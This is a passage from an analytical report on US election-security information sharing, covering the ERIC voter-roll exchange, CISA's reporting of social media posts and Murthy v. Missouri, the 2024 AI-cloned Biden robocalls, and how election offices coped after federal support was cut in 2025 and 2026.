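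States have to send ERIC whole lists of voters and drivers, which are much more personal than a sensor's metadata. But ERIC's director, Shane Hamlin, says in PBS's *Three more states withdraw from voter data organization* (2023) that ERIC "is never connected to any state's voter registration system". ERIC can tell Ohio that an entry looks outdated but cannot delete it.

From 2013 to February 2023, ERIC flagged more than 35 million registrations that appeared out of date, according to Poynter (2023). Some of those flags will have been mistakes. Alabama left ERIC even though its secretary of state said the programme had helped the state find 222,000 possible moves to other states, along with tens of thousands of dead or duplicate voters.

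### Nine departures

Far-right activists began to target ERIC in early 2022, according to the NPR investigation *How the far right tore apart one of the best tools* (Parks, 2023). ERIC had 32 member states at its height. Louisiana left first, in July 2022, and Alabama followed in January 2023. Florida, Missouri and West Virginia gave notice together on 6 March, and Ohio, Iowa and Virginia had left by August. Texas gave notice on 20 July, after Republican leaders pushed for withdrawal and passed legislation for it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas begins withdrawal from multistate partnership to clean voter rolls* (2023).

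Before the three states left ERIC together in March, they proposed new policies at a members' meeting in February but failed to win over the other states, according to Government Technology's *Breaking Up with ERIC*. They objected to a rule that allowed up to two non-voting board seats for election experts who were not state officials. Mac Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, complained that this created an "opportunity for partisanship". Jay Ashcroft of Missouri said ERIC would not require its members to help tackle voter fraud that crosses state lines.

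Other critics disliked a rule that members must contact residents who are eligible to vote but not registered. Trump said ERIC "pumps the rolls" for Democrats. Democracy Docket's *What Is the Voter Roll Organization ERIC?* lists these reasons, along with conspiracy theories and vague worries about privacy. The site openly takes the Democratic side in election disputes, but its list matches what the departing officials said.

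Ashcroft wanted ERIC to demand more of its members on fraud, while critics of the mailings wanted it to demand less. ERIC could have let each state choose its services, but the mailings were probably part of a bargain between states that care most about removing outdated names and states that care most about registering people. If either group could drop the service it cared less about, the other would have less reason to stay.

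*The Great Exit* (2023), a paper from FGA, an advocacy group that wanted more states to leave ERIC, went further. It called ERIC "politically driven" and claimed that it had failed to help states maintain their lists. The paper argues that lists need constant maintenance because more than 43 million Americans changed address in 2021. But that is a reason to want an exchange, because a state cannot see from its own records who has registered elsewhere.

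Departures damage a matching exchange more than a warning service, because every pair of members can compare lists. With n members there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 32 states make 496 pairs. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Follow-Up Information from the Office of the Secretary of State* later listed 24 member states, plus the District of Columbia. Twenty-four states make 276 pairs, so losing a quarter of the states removed 44% of the pairs. The real loss depends on where people move, and may well be greater because Florida and Texas attract many newcomers.

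The states that left ERIC lost more. Few had specific plans for replacing it when they announced their departure. By the end of 2023, officials were facing new obstacles and costs in replacing just some of the data, according to Votebeat's *Documents show Republican-led states struggling to clean voter rolls after leaving ERIC* (2023).

ERIC lost more than a quarter of its states although no federal agency was at its centre, while only two counties nationwide disconnected a sensor that depended on federal money. Some officials trusted the federally funded programme more. Ohio left ERIC in June 2023, less than a year after LaRose had recommended Albert sensors to Congress. Florida, which was already putting sensors in its counties in 2018, left the same month. Federal involvement can cause distrust, as the secretaries of state showed in 2017, but it cannot explain these decisions. A more likely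 explanation is that ERIC dealt with voter lists and fraud, which the dispute over the 2020 election had turned into a test of party loyalty. The sensors dealt with malicious internet addresses, which attracted much less political attention. Even so, some Republican states stayed in ERIC, including Georgia, Kentucky, South Carolina and Utah.

### Reporting false claims to social media companies

During the 2020 election, a clerk who saw a post with the wrong date for the vote could report it to the Center for Internet Security. According to the Center's *After Action Report* (2021), CISA and the two national associations of state election officials helped develop this channel. CISA also took reports from state and local officials and relayed them to social media companies, a practice its staff called "switchboarding". The companies then decided whether the posts broke their own rules.

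The reports covered false claims about where and when to vote, ballot drop boxes, and results that did not yet exist. Half of the Center's cases came in the week before Election Day or immediately after it, according to The National Memo's *Study*, and the claims became more conspiratorial as counting began.

The Election Integrity Partnership, a separate coalition of research organisations, also tracked false claims and reported them to companies. Its report, *The Long Fuse*, says that it handled 639 cases and that the companies labelled, blocked or removed about 35% of the web addresses it sent them. They left the rest alone, which suggests that they were using their own judgement. They may have found a message from the Department of Homeland Security harder to ignore.

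An election office that reported a false claim was passing on something a member of the public had said, whereas a sensor reports on the county's own network and ERIC's members send records they already hold. The person who made the claim had not joined any exchange, probably never learned of the report, and had no way to contest it.

The Partnership had also noticed that dozens of federal agencies supported elections, but none focused on false election claims from inside the United States or had authority over them. The researchers saw this as a gap for outside groups to fill, but a critic of CISA could see it as a reason for the agency to stay out.

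### What the committee found, and how CISA's part ended

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee (2023) investigated what it regarded as censorship. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, testified that CISA had engaged in switchboarding in 2018 and 2020 but no longer did so. In response, the committee cited messages from February 2021 in which CISA staff flagged a post to Facebook "at the request of an elections stakeholder", and a July 2022 meeting at which Kim Wyman, then CISA's senior adviser on election security, said the agency was "currently transferring this work" to the sharing centres.

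The evidence supports a narrower criticism than the committee's charge that agencies, companies and researchers had conspired to silence conservatives. It shows that the practice lasted longer than Mayorkas had said, and that CISA handed the work to exchanges it paid for instead of simply ending it. That was not much of a separation. It also meant that the Center for Internet Security could be running a county's network sensor while passing on complaints about what people in that county wrote online. That would have given Coffman a much better reason to ask about the Center's role than its brief partnership in 2018.

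CISA pulled back more than was needed to address its critics' complaint about switchboarding. It had no contact with any social media company on Election Day 2023, and it stopped correcting false claims in real time on its own website, according to Michigan Public (2024). Those corrections did not involve asking anyone to remove a post. By May 2024 CISA and the FBI had resumed some communication with the companies, according to Senator Mark Warner, but officials remained wary. In 2025 the government cited the flagging work as one reason for cutting support to election offices.

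### The election officials' defence

In the Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Amici Curiae Election Officials in Support of Neither Party*, a bipartisan group of current and former election officials told the Supreme Court why they wanted to keep talking to social media companies. Voting rules differ between thousands of jurisdictions and can change at the last minute, as when a wildfire in Colorado disrupted election preparations. A company in California cannot keep track of all this, and companies often contact officials first. Officials also report posts that threaten election workers or publish their home addresses. The brief argued that the law allows officials to inform a company, and even press their views on it, as long as the company makes the final decision.

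This is Hayek's argument about local knowledge, and it is convincing for a claim about polling hours in the clerk's own county, but less so for a claim that somebody stole a national election. The clerk may be sure that the second claim is false, but has no local knowledge that would settle it and is one of the people it accuses.

### What *Murthy v. Missouri* decided

Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued dozens of federal officials and agencies for allegedly pressuring companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A federal trial judge barred many of the officials from pressing the companies. The Fifth Circuit appeals court first left CISA out of the order, then added it. In the revised ruling, which Techdirt quoted and criticised as barely explained, the judges decided that switchboarding had been "[s]omething more" than relaying reports.

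The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), on 26 June. The majority ruled on standing, which requires a person who sues to have suffered, or be about to suffer, an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a company would soon restrict one of them in response to something one of the officials did.

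They could not. The companies had their own reasons to moderate posts, and some of their restrictions began before the government contacts that the plaintiffs complained about. The plaintiff most relevant to elections was Jim Hoft, who runs a news website. Hoft blamed Twitter's policy on hacked material, which he said the FBI had influenced, but his own declaration showed that Twitter had applied a different rule, against posting private intimate images. The majority found no evidence linking past restrictions on Hoft to the FBI or CISA.

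The ruling therefore does not establish that CISA's practice was lawful. It does include a finding of fact that officials played a role in at least some of the companies' decisions, while the companies often used their own judgement.

The parties signed a settlement in March 2026 that ended the case and binds CISA for ten years, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Consent Decree*. CISA may not dictate companies' decisions about posts or threaten them with punishment to make them remove protected speech. It may still give them information "that the companies are free to use as they wish". The restriction protects only the plaintiffs' posts, on five platforms, and the parties made no admission about the facts. So CISA could still forward a clerk's report about a wrong polling date, provided it threatened nobody.

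The settlement is weak evidence about what happened in 2020, because by 2026 the two sides largely agreed. One former plaintiff was running the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case. The settlement opens with Trump's accusation that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights", but according to Mayorkas, most of the switchboarding happened in 2018 and 2020, during Trump's first term.

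### Which objections could better design have met?

Some of the critics objected to things that the organisers could have changed, and others believed things that were false.

| Objection | What it distrusts | What could have met it |
|---|---|---|
| A county cannot check what its sensor sends out | Use of data | A copy of everything sent, which the county's own technician can read |
| Commissioners did not know about the sensor | Scope | Their signature before anyone installs it |
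| The Center is part of the political left | Motives | Very little, since the evidence was already public |
| ERIC's outside board members are partisan | Motives | A board made up only of state officials |
| ERIC makes states contact unregistered people | Scope | Optional mailings, at the risk of losing other members |
| A federal agency reports citizens' posts | Scope | Local officials report directly, and only on voting procedures |
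| Nobody can see which posts officials reported | Use of data | A public log of each report and the company's decision |

The easiest of these remedies is to let the county read what its sensor sends. Hale and the Center's spokesman may have described the sensor accurately, but they were asking Coffman to take their word for it. With that access, a technician in Lincoln County could have checked a week of outgoing records against the Center's promise about metadata. This might have convinced Davis, who asked for more information, but probably not Blechschmidt, who believed that the 2020 election was stolen and said the county neither wanted nor needed the sensor.

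A public log of flagged posts would also have drawn attention to false claims that few people had seen. Publishing it a few months after the election would have avoided most of that problem. The committee would then have had less to expose, and election officials could have shown how many of their reports concerned polling places and dates.

Keeping the three jobs apart would also have helped. ERIC had nothing to do with network security, so its troubles did not directly damage the EI-ISAC. The Center, however, combined sensors, warnings and reports of false claims in one organisation, so distrust of its most political activity could easily spread to its most technical one.

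Programme design helps less when officials face pressure from voters who believe something false. A secretary of state who knows that ERIC cannot alter a voter list may still leave because the party's activists think it can. In that case, the secretary's stated complaints may be partly excuses, and a concession on board seats would not bring the state back. Outsiders cannot measure how often this happened. Texas, where party members campaigned for the withdrawal, looks more like such a case than Missouri, which had at least proposed specific changes.

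Timing and personal contact may matter more than any safeguard. In 2018 Kammi Foote, who ran elections in Inyo County, California, which had about 10,000 registered voters, was nervous about letting federal staff examine her systems, so she first asked colleagues in Colorado about it. She told AP that when the visitors came, she was reassured to find they were "not partisan, ideologue people". She was also getting a sensor, and had met the people behind the programme before anyone sent her a memo about them.

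## Suspicious letters, bomb threats and cloned voices, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, somebody mailed suspicious letters to election offices in at least five states. Some contained fentanyl, and investigators intercepted others before they arrived. In September 2024, another batch went to election officials in more than a dozen states. Warnings about these letters spread much faster than warnings about hacking had in 2016.

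### The photograph of an envelope

Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's chief election official, described one of those warnings in a 2025 letter to Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security. Walker reported on the letter in *‘Serious consequences’: Pennsylvania official warns feds against cuts to election security programs*. Schmidt wrote that election offices received envelopes containing an unknown white powder during the 2024 election. Within hours, CISA's security advisers were sharing a photograph of one envelope with the postal inspector and election offices so they could intercept the rest.

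In 2024, the person opening the mail could use the photograph in the warning to recognize a suspicious envelope, whereas only technicians could use the FBI's 2016 list of IP addresses.

The warning could also reach some offices before the letters did, because letters posted on the same day arrive in different towns on different days. Sending the photograph to the postal inspector was probably the most valuable step for the smallest offices, because an inspector who knows what to look for can stop a letter before it reaches a township clerk who has not checked email that week.

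Schmidt was arguing against cuts to CISA and gave no figure for how many letters the photograph helped stop, so his account is better evidence of how fast the warning moved than of how much harm it prevented.

### Bomb threats on Election Day

On 5 November 2024, emailed bomb threats reached polling places and election offices in several states. The FBI said that day that none appeared credible and that many seemed to come from Russian email domains. According to Schmidt, CISA notified election officials about the threats during voting.

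An office that receives a bomb threat cannot judge it alone, so it has to take the threat seriously. It can judge better once it learns that offices in other states received similar emails the same day, because someone who threatens many distant buildings at once has probably not been inside any of them. At least two polling places in Fulton County, Georgia, closed for about half an hour after bomb threats. Recognising the pattern can shorten a closure, but police still have to search each building, because an attacker could hide one real bomb among the hoaxes.

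In 2016 the government waited until 29 December to attribute the attacks on state election systems to Russia. In 2024 the FBI could mention Russia within hours of the bomb threats, partly because it made a weaker claim, that many of them appeared to come from Russian email domains. Anyone can open an account with a Russian email provider, so the domain does not identify the sender. Election offices could decide whether to reopen without knowing who sent the threats.

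### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and included "malarkey", one of Biden's favourite words. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, fined Kramer in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the source of these details.

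The fake was quick and cheap to make. Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The magician used voice software from Eleven Labs and charged $150. A calling firm that Kramer had approached on Friday placed 9,581 calls on Sunday, the last at 7:12 p.m.

Kramer had the robocalls display the phone number of the treasurer of a group that was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name. At about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the robocalls were due to start, a man called the treasurer about the "political call" he had just received. The treasurer dismissed it. By about 8 p.m., when the last robocalls had already gone out, the treasurer had received ten more calls from strangers.

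The treasurer reported the calls to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office on Monday morning. That same day the office's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) told the public that the voice appeared to be artificial. The warning came too late to stop any of the calls, but it gave voters a day to learn that the message was false.

One person interviewed by Granite Post said New Hampshire was "lucky" that people in the write-in campaign noticed and reported the calls. It was not entirely luck, because Kramer told investigators he had chosen to display the treasurer's number partly because of the treasurer's media contacts. Someone who wanted the calls to go unnoticed would have displayed a number that nobody answers, and the first complaint might have come after the primary.

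### Who traced the calls, and who heard about them

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had disguised the number. But this changes only the number shown on the recipient's phone. Each telephone company still knows which company passed it the call, so investigators can work backwards. The Industry Traceback Group, a telephone industry consortium that does this, found that Lingo Telecom had put many of the calls on the network. Lingo named Life Corporation. Voice Broadcasting, a calling firm whose client was Kramer, had used Life Corporation's equipment.

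The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) that the state had identified the source of the calls by 6 February, 16 days after they were made. The public learned the rest from the magician, who came forward on 23 February. Kramer took responsibility three days later.

A task force of 51 attorneys general worked with New Hampshire on the investigation and sent Life Corporation a joint warning, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Issues Bipartisan Warning* (2024). The FCC told all American telephone companies that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours. On 8 February the FCC also confirmed that its existing restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated voices.

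These routes went to prosecutors and telephone companies and bypassed election offices. That made sense for stopping the calls, because a county clerk in Ohio cannot block a robocall. But if the calls came to Ohio, the clerk would have to answer worried voters, and would probably have heard about New Hampshire from the news.

### A fine, an acquittal and an unpaid judgment

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each one it checked, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo settled separately for $1 million and agreed to verify its customers more carefully.

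In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of all 11 felony counts of voter suppression and all 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted creating the calls but told jurors he had meant them as a warning about AI.

The League of Women Voters and several voters also sued. Three companies settled, and Kramer never responded, so the court ruled against him on all four claims and barred him from doing anything similar, according to Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. In November 2025 the court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. Kramer said he would not pay them or the FCC's fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

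Investigators traced the calls in 16 days, but the criminal case took 17 months and the civil judgment took 22. The telephone companies have probably felt more pressure than Kramer. They want to stay in business, and any future caller will need one of them.

### Rehearsing with deepfakes in Arizona

In December 2023, a month before the New Hampshire calls, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, held an exercise that tested the state's election officials with deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people.

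Another state could borrow such an exercise as easily as the Belfer ones, because it needs only a script and a recording of somebody the participants know. Kramer's recording cost $150 and took 76 minutes to make. A secretary of state could consent to a recording in their own cloned voice that orders a county to close its polling places early. Officials who know they are in an exercise will be more suspicious than usual, so the results would make them look better prepared than they are. But an office would still find out whether anybody knows which number to call to check the order.

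### AI and election offices by the 2026 midterms

On 16 October 2026, 18 days before the midterm elections, the FBI and CISA warned election officials, campaigns and voters about AI-written emails and texts designed to steal passwords. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reported that attackers could make such messages appear to come from an election authority or a campaign. The agencies advised people to check the sender, avoid unfamiliar links and not share passwords.

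Unlike the photograph of the envelope, this alert gave offices nothing specific to look for. As EconoTimes describes it, the alert concerned a method and included no sender, subject line or address. A 2022 FBI alert was more specific. It told election officials about a campaign of emails disguised as invoices that could be used to collect their login details, according to CISA's *FBI Releases PIN on Phishing Campaign against U.S. Election Officials* (2022). A clerk could act on that by treating every unexpected invoice with suspicion for a few weeks.

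Cloned voices are a more direct threat to offices. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been impersonating senior officials, including those in state governments, since at least 2023. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) describes how the target receives an AI-generated voice message or text, moves to an encrypted messaging app, and is then asked for something such as copies of personal documents or a wire transfer. The FBI did not single out elections, but a secretary of state is a senior state official, and thousands of clerks are used to doing what that person's office asks.

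Neither warning, as these two outlets reported it, identified an election office that had lost money, data or voting time to an AI-made attack. The documented damage to offices comes from ordinary methods, such as the Word document that Russian intelligence sent to Florida counties in 2016 and the phishing email that led to ransomware in Illinois. The lack of reported AI cases is only mildly reassuring, because offices have always been slow to admit break-ins and victims often cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote an email. Federal channels for passing on foreign threats were also at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN story quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

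Election workers also face threats of violence. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, interviewed in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), blamed misinformation for these threats and said AI-supported conspiracy theories were part of the cause. In October, the FBI (2026) issued a public alert explaining how to report threats to election workers, but it did not mention AI. How much AI adds to the problem is therefore a matter of judgement.

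### False content aimed at voters

Most of the AI activity reported in 2026 targeted voters, and election offices could do little about much of it. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from it. A Texas county clerk has no special knowledge of a Senate candidate's conduct, so alerting clerks would not have helped.

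*The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites covering 14 states, which researchers think was built to make chatbots favour certain candidates. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the social media company X suspended more than 13,000 accounts in suspected Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations.

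Companies increasingly supply the public evidence on these operations. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026), a Brennan Center analysis, relies on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening while AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread.

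An office can do much more when the false content is about its own work. In October 2024 a fake video showed someone destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county's election board could see that the materials were not its own, and Schmidt credited CISA and other agencies with debunking the video quickly. No company or federal agency could have supplied the board's local knowledge, the kind Hayek had in mind, as quickly.

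Fake registration pages affect both voters and election offices. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes messages that tell people they are not registered to vote and link to an imitation of the state's website, which collects their personal details. The voter is the victim, but the office will hear about it and may be the first to notice that several people have received the same text. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) cites a count by the security company Check Point of new web addresses registered in January 2026 alone, with about 1,300 containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote". Many of those addresses must belong to real campaigns and civic groups, so the count indicates how many addresses need checking, not how many are scams.

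In another October alert, the FBI (2026) advised voters to tell it about false information on when, where or how to vote, and to report suspicious posts through social media companies' own tools. Reporting a post directly to the company avoids the objection that ended CISA's "switchboarding", because no federal agency passes on the complaint. But a company will find it harder to judge a complaint from a stranger than one from the clerk who sets the polling hours.

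### Why these warnings moved

Unlike the 2016 intrusions, the letters, the bomb threats and the New Hampshire calls could be noticed without log files and described to other offices without declassifying anything. The danger was also immediate, so officials did not leave warnings in an inbox for a week, as they might with a list of IP addresses.

Reporting also did no harm to the reporter's reputation. An office with an intruder in its network may have ignored an update or shared a password, but an office that receives a bomb threat has done nothing wrong. The New Hampshire treasurer spent an evening and the whole of the next day on reporting, but had nothing to be ashamed of. Reporting the letters and bomb threats took almost no extra effort, because any office would call the police anyway. The warning was a by-product of that call, much as prices in Hayek's account carry information as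 a by-product of trade.

The comparison with 2016 is not entirely fair. Letters and bomb threats are obvious, so they are the easiest attacks to share information about. The speed of these warnings is therefore weak evidence that federal agencies had become better at sharing information about more difficult cases.

### When every copy is different

A photograph of an envelope helps only if the next envelope looks similar. Mass attackers used to send the same message to many targets because writing a separate one for each took too long. AI removes most of that work. Max Gannon, who manages a team at the security company Cofense, told Markovic that AI had "erased the clumsy mistakes that once gave these scams away".

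Exact matching protects fewer offices the more an attacker varies the message. If an attacker writes to all N local offices and sends each version to m of them, one report can protect at most m − 1 other offices, and covering the whole country takes about N/m reports. If all 7,834 offices receive the same email, one report is enough. If the attacker writes a new version for every ten offices, it takes about 780, but members of the Center for Internet Security's situation room made only about 50 reports in the 2024 election. If every office receives its own version, a report can't protect any other office by exact matching.

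The same applies to malicious code. Security software can recognise a known file by its fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, but a small change to the file produces a new fingerprint. Attackers varied their code long before AI, and AI lets less skilled people do it more often. The code usually still has to contact the attacker, so a list of hostile internet addresses remains somewhat useful until the attacker changes those too.

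| Attack | What other offices could recognise | How easily AI could vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Powder letters, 2024 | The look of the envelope | Easy to redesign, but somebody must still post each one |
| Bomb threats, 2024 | Russian email domains, many threats in one day | Wording is easy; the timing would still stand out |
| Fake Biden calls, 2024 | One recording, one displayed number | Each voter could hear a different message |
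| Invoice emails, 2022 | The theme | Each office could get a different theme |
| Stolen passwords and login codes | The request itself | Hard, because the attacker needs the answer |

The last row suggests that it is still worth warning offices to check any request for a password, a payment, a login code or an action such as closing a polling place. An attacker can change the sender, the story and the voice, but eventually has to make such a request, so this warning stays useful longer than one about a particular email. However, checking requests is a working practice, and working practices have always spread more slowly than indicators.

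Warnings also have to travel faster than the attack. The photograph could reach offices before letters still in the mail, but Kramer's 9,581 calls took about an hour, and an attacker can email every election office in the country in less time. An exchange can't warn later victims if an attack reaches everyone at once.

Varied attacks also make the central analysts more important, because an analyst who sees 200 different emails may notice that they all lead to the same server or arrived within the same ten minutes. Analysts can only do this if offices forward messages that merely look odd. Offices have no reason to be embarrassed about reporting a message they did not fall for, but they will spot fewer of these messages as they become more convincing.

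Some defences work without any reports. AI can write a convincing email in a county's name but cannot get the attacker a .gov address, so Ohio's order to its counties should remain effective unless the attacker has broken into a real account. Against cloned voices, the FBI's December 2025 alert on impersonation (FBI, 2025) recommends agreeing on a secret word with family members. This would not work for Michigan's 1,520 city and township clerks, because a word known to so many people would soon leak.

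The clerk would do better to hang up and call the state office on a number already posted on the wall. A state could require every office to do this, and the rule would protect a clerk even if nobody had reported a similar call before. But it works only if someone at the state office answers the phone, including at eight o'clock on election night.

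## After federal support was withdrawn, 2025 to 2026

In early 2026, the federal government was telling local officials that it still offered the same cybersecurity services as before. Paul Lux, the Republican who runs elections in Okaloosa County, Florida, had not heard of any Florida county that had received them recently, according to LAist's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*. To check on federal support, he suggested, "try calling somebody at CISA and see who answers the phone". Seven years earlier, every local office in Florida belonged to the exchange that CISA funded.

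In 2025 the federal government removed most of the hub that had connected election offices since 2018, while thousands of local offices kept much the same staff and machines. This is the closest thing to an experiment in removing the hub, but the effects are hard to isolate because officials' trust in the federal government changed at the same time, and the number of attacks may have changed too.

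### From the first cuts to the midterms

In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, CISA put 17 election-security employees on leave, according to *Trump zeroes in on election security*. The National Association of Secretaries of State had passed a resolution against the critical infrastructure designation in 2017, but it now wrote to Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, to defend what the designation had led to, including federal support for the EI-ISAC. Weeks later CISA stopped funding the EI-ISAC and the MS-ISAC, which together had cost it about $10 million a year. CISA said it needed to focus on "mission critical areas", according to Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026).

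Other federal help shrank too. The administration cut about 1,000 employees from CISA, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). The FBI closed a task force that had investigated foreign influence operations and shared what it found with state and local officials, the Brennan Center reports. In November 2025, for the first time in years, CISA did not open its Election Day situation room, and nobody else ran one.

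In 2026 Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars from CISA's budget, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, but it also directed DHS to restore the EI-ISAC's funding. It did so in an explanatory statement to a spending law in April, and such statements usually bind an agency less firmly than the law itself. In September Padilla and Morelle (2026), two Democrats in Congress, wrote to DHS that the money had still not arrived. Alex Padilla, now a senator, had complained in 2017, as California's secretary of state, that DHS had failed to warn the state about Russian scanning.

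By then DHS had a new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who promised to restart election security assistance. On 17 July CISA told states by email that it would publish a plan within 30 days, according to the television station KQ2. On 10 August it held a conference call with state officials, one of its first broad attempts to reach them before the midterms, according to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. The plan came out on 24 September, more than five weeks late and 40 days before the election. Voting had begun in Minnesota six days earlier. "Yeah, nice effort," Cisco Aguilar, Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News.

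In the 13-page plan, CISA advised offices to require a second proof of identity for access to voter databases, keep logs, use paper ballots and have bipartisan pairs handle them, as *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) describes. The advice is sound but mostly familiar, and Ohio had made some of these measures compulsory in 2019. CISA did not mention the EI-ISAC or any specific threat from Russia, Iran or China in 2026. Offices that had kept up with their security would have learned little from the plan, and 40 days was too short for the others to do much.

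### What took the hub's place

States found substitutes for most of the services, but the substitutes were uneven and usually cost money.

| Service | Before the cuts | In 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings between states | The EI-ISAC, free to every election office | A paid EI-ISAC, phone calls, email lists and association meetings | Votebeat |
| Election Day situation room | CISA took part | The EI-ISAC planned its own, without DHS | LAist |
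| Test break-ins | CISA, free but slow | Private companies, for about $250,000 in Minnesota | ABC News |
| Scans and security assessments | CISA, free | State agencies in Georgia; companies or nonprofits, for a fee, in Pennsylvania | Votebeat |
| Federal threat briefings | 30 for Georgia in 2020 | None for Georgia by the middle of the year | NOTUS |

If all 50 states paid as much as Minnesota for penetration tests, the total would be $12.5 million, more than the $10 million CISA saved by dropping both exchanges. That $10 million had paid for different work, so this doesn't prove that the cuts cost more than they saved. But states that buy the same service separately lose the savings of a single joint purchase, and each needs someone who can tell a good supplier from a bad one.

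Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, a Democrat, said that states had found ways to replace almost all the services. The exception was intelligence, which he said was "not something that we can just go to a store and buy". Some states may have lost less than his comment suggests. In 2020, officials in two of the states GAO interviewed said the classified briefings had contained nothing that wasn't already public. Other states did use the briefings. Stephanie Thomas, Connecticut's Democratic secretary of state, said in *State officials say the Trump administration has been absent on election security* that her office had prepared public information campaigns against false claims because briefings had warned it to expect them. Simon and Thomas both asked the federal government to continue the briefings and said they got no response.

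West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, a Republican, partly replaced the federal support by hiring an election security adviser who was leaving CISA. The adviser presumably brought years of contacts and knowledge of how other states had handled the same problems. Only a few states could do this because the number of advisers was limited. The advisers also could not bring the incoming reports from other states.

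### Who could not pay

The EI-ISAC survived by charging for membership, but by June 2026 it had less than 20% of the members it had before the cut. Marci Andino, who used to run elections in South Carolina and now runs the exchange, said some offices could still join for free under plans their states had bought. She said her staff struggled to reach those offices to tell them: "We're having to say, 'Hey, we're still here.'"

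It is difficult to ask officials to pay for an exchange they had not heard of when it was free. In the Brennan Center's 2023 survey, only 37% of local officials had heard of it. Many township clerks did not know about the exchange before or after it began charging fees. Lux, who chaired the exchange until 2026, hoped to make arrangements for small jurisdictions that could not afford the fees.

Money is probably only part of the explanation for the collapse. States have long passed the EI-ISAC's alerts to offices that never joined, so an office that pays dues supports warnings that others may get anyway. Each office therefore has a reason to wait for its neighbours to pay for the exchange, just as Strumpf's regions wait for their neighbours to pay for an experiment. Each departure also leaves fewer reports to share, which makes membership worth less to those who remain. A state that pays for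 all its offices solves much of this problem. Officials from Georgia, Minnesota, New Mexico and Washington, which include states of both parties, told NOTUS that they had paid fees to the MS-ISAC in 2026.

In April 2026, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told a hearing organised by House Democrats that 75% of election officials in a recent survey said their state and local governments had not provided enough resources to make up for the cuts at CISA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026).

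The 75% figure measures opinion about budgets, which election officials rarely think are sufficient, and does not show how many officials had ever used CISA. Most local officials in the Brennan Center's 2023 survey had not heard of CISA's scanning service, and many of the agencies that officials in its 2025 survey reported working with were probably local. Many small offices therefore lost help that had reached them only indirectly, through a state that had federal support.

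The contacts that did exist were easily lost. Aghogho Edevbie, Michigan's deputy secretary of state, told the hearing that local officials had been writing to people at CISA when the replies suddenly stopped, presumably because those people had lost their jobs.

### What a smaller exchange can see

An information exchange is most useful when the same attack hits several places and none of them knows about the others. A state official quoted in *State officials say the Trump administration has been absent on election security* gave the example of an attack on three states. The official said each state could describe its own case, but "we don't know what's happening in other states."

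Losing members damages this ability more than the number of lost members suggests. Suppose an attacker tries k offices at random and a share p of all offices belongs to the exchange. Its analysts need at least two reports to see a pattern. Even if every member notices the attack and reports it, the chance that at least two of the targets are members is

1 − (1 − p)^k − kp(1 − p)^(k−1)

In 2020 about 34% of local offices belonged to the EI-ISAC. If it kept a fifth of them, the share would be about 7%.

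| Offices attacked | Chance of two reports with 34% membership | With 7% membership |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 15% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 87% |

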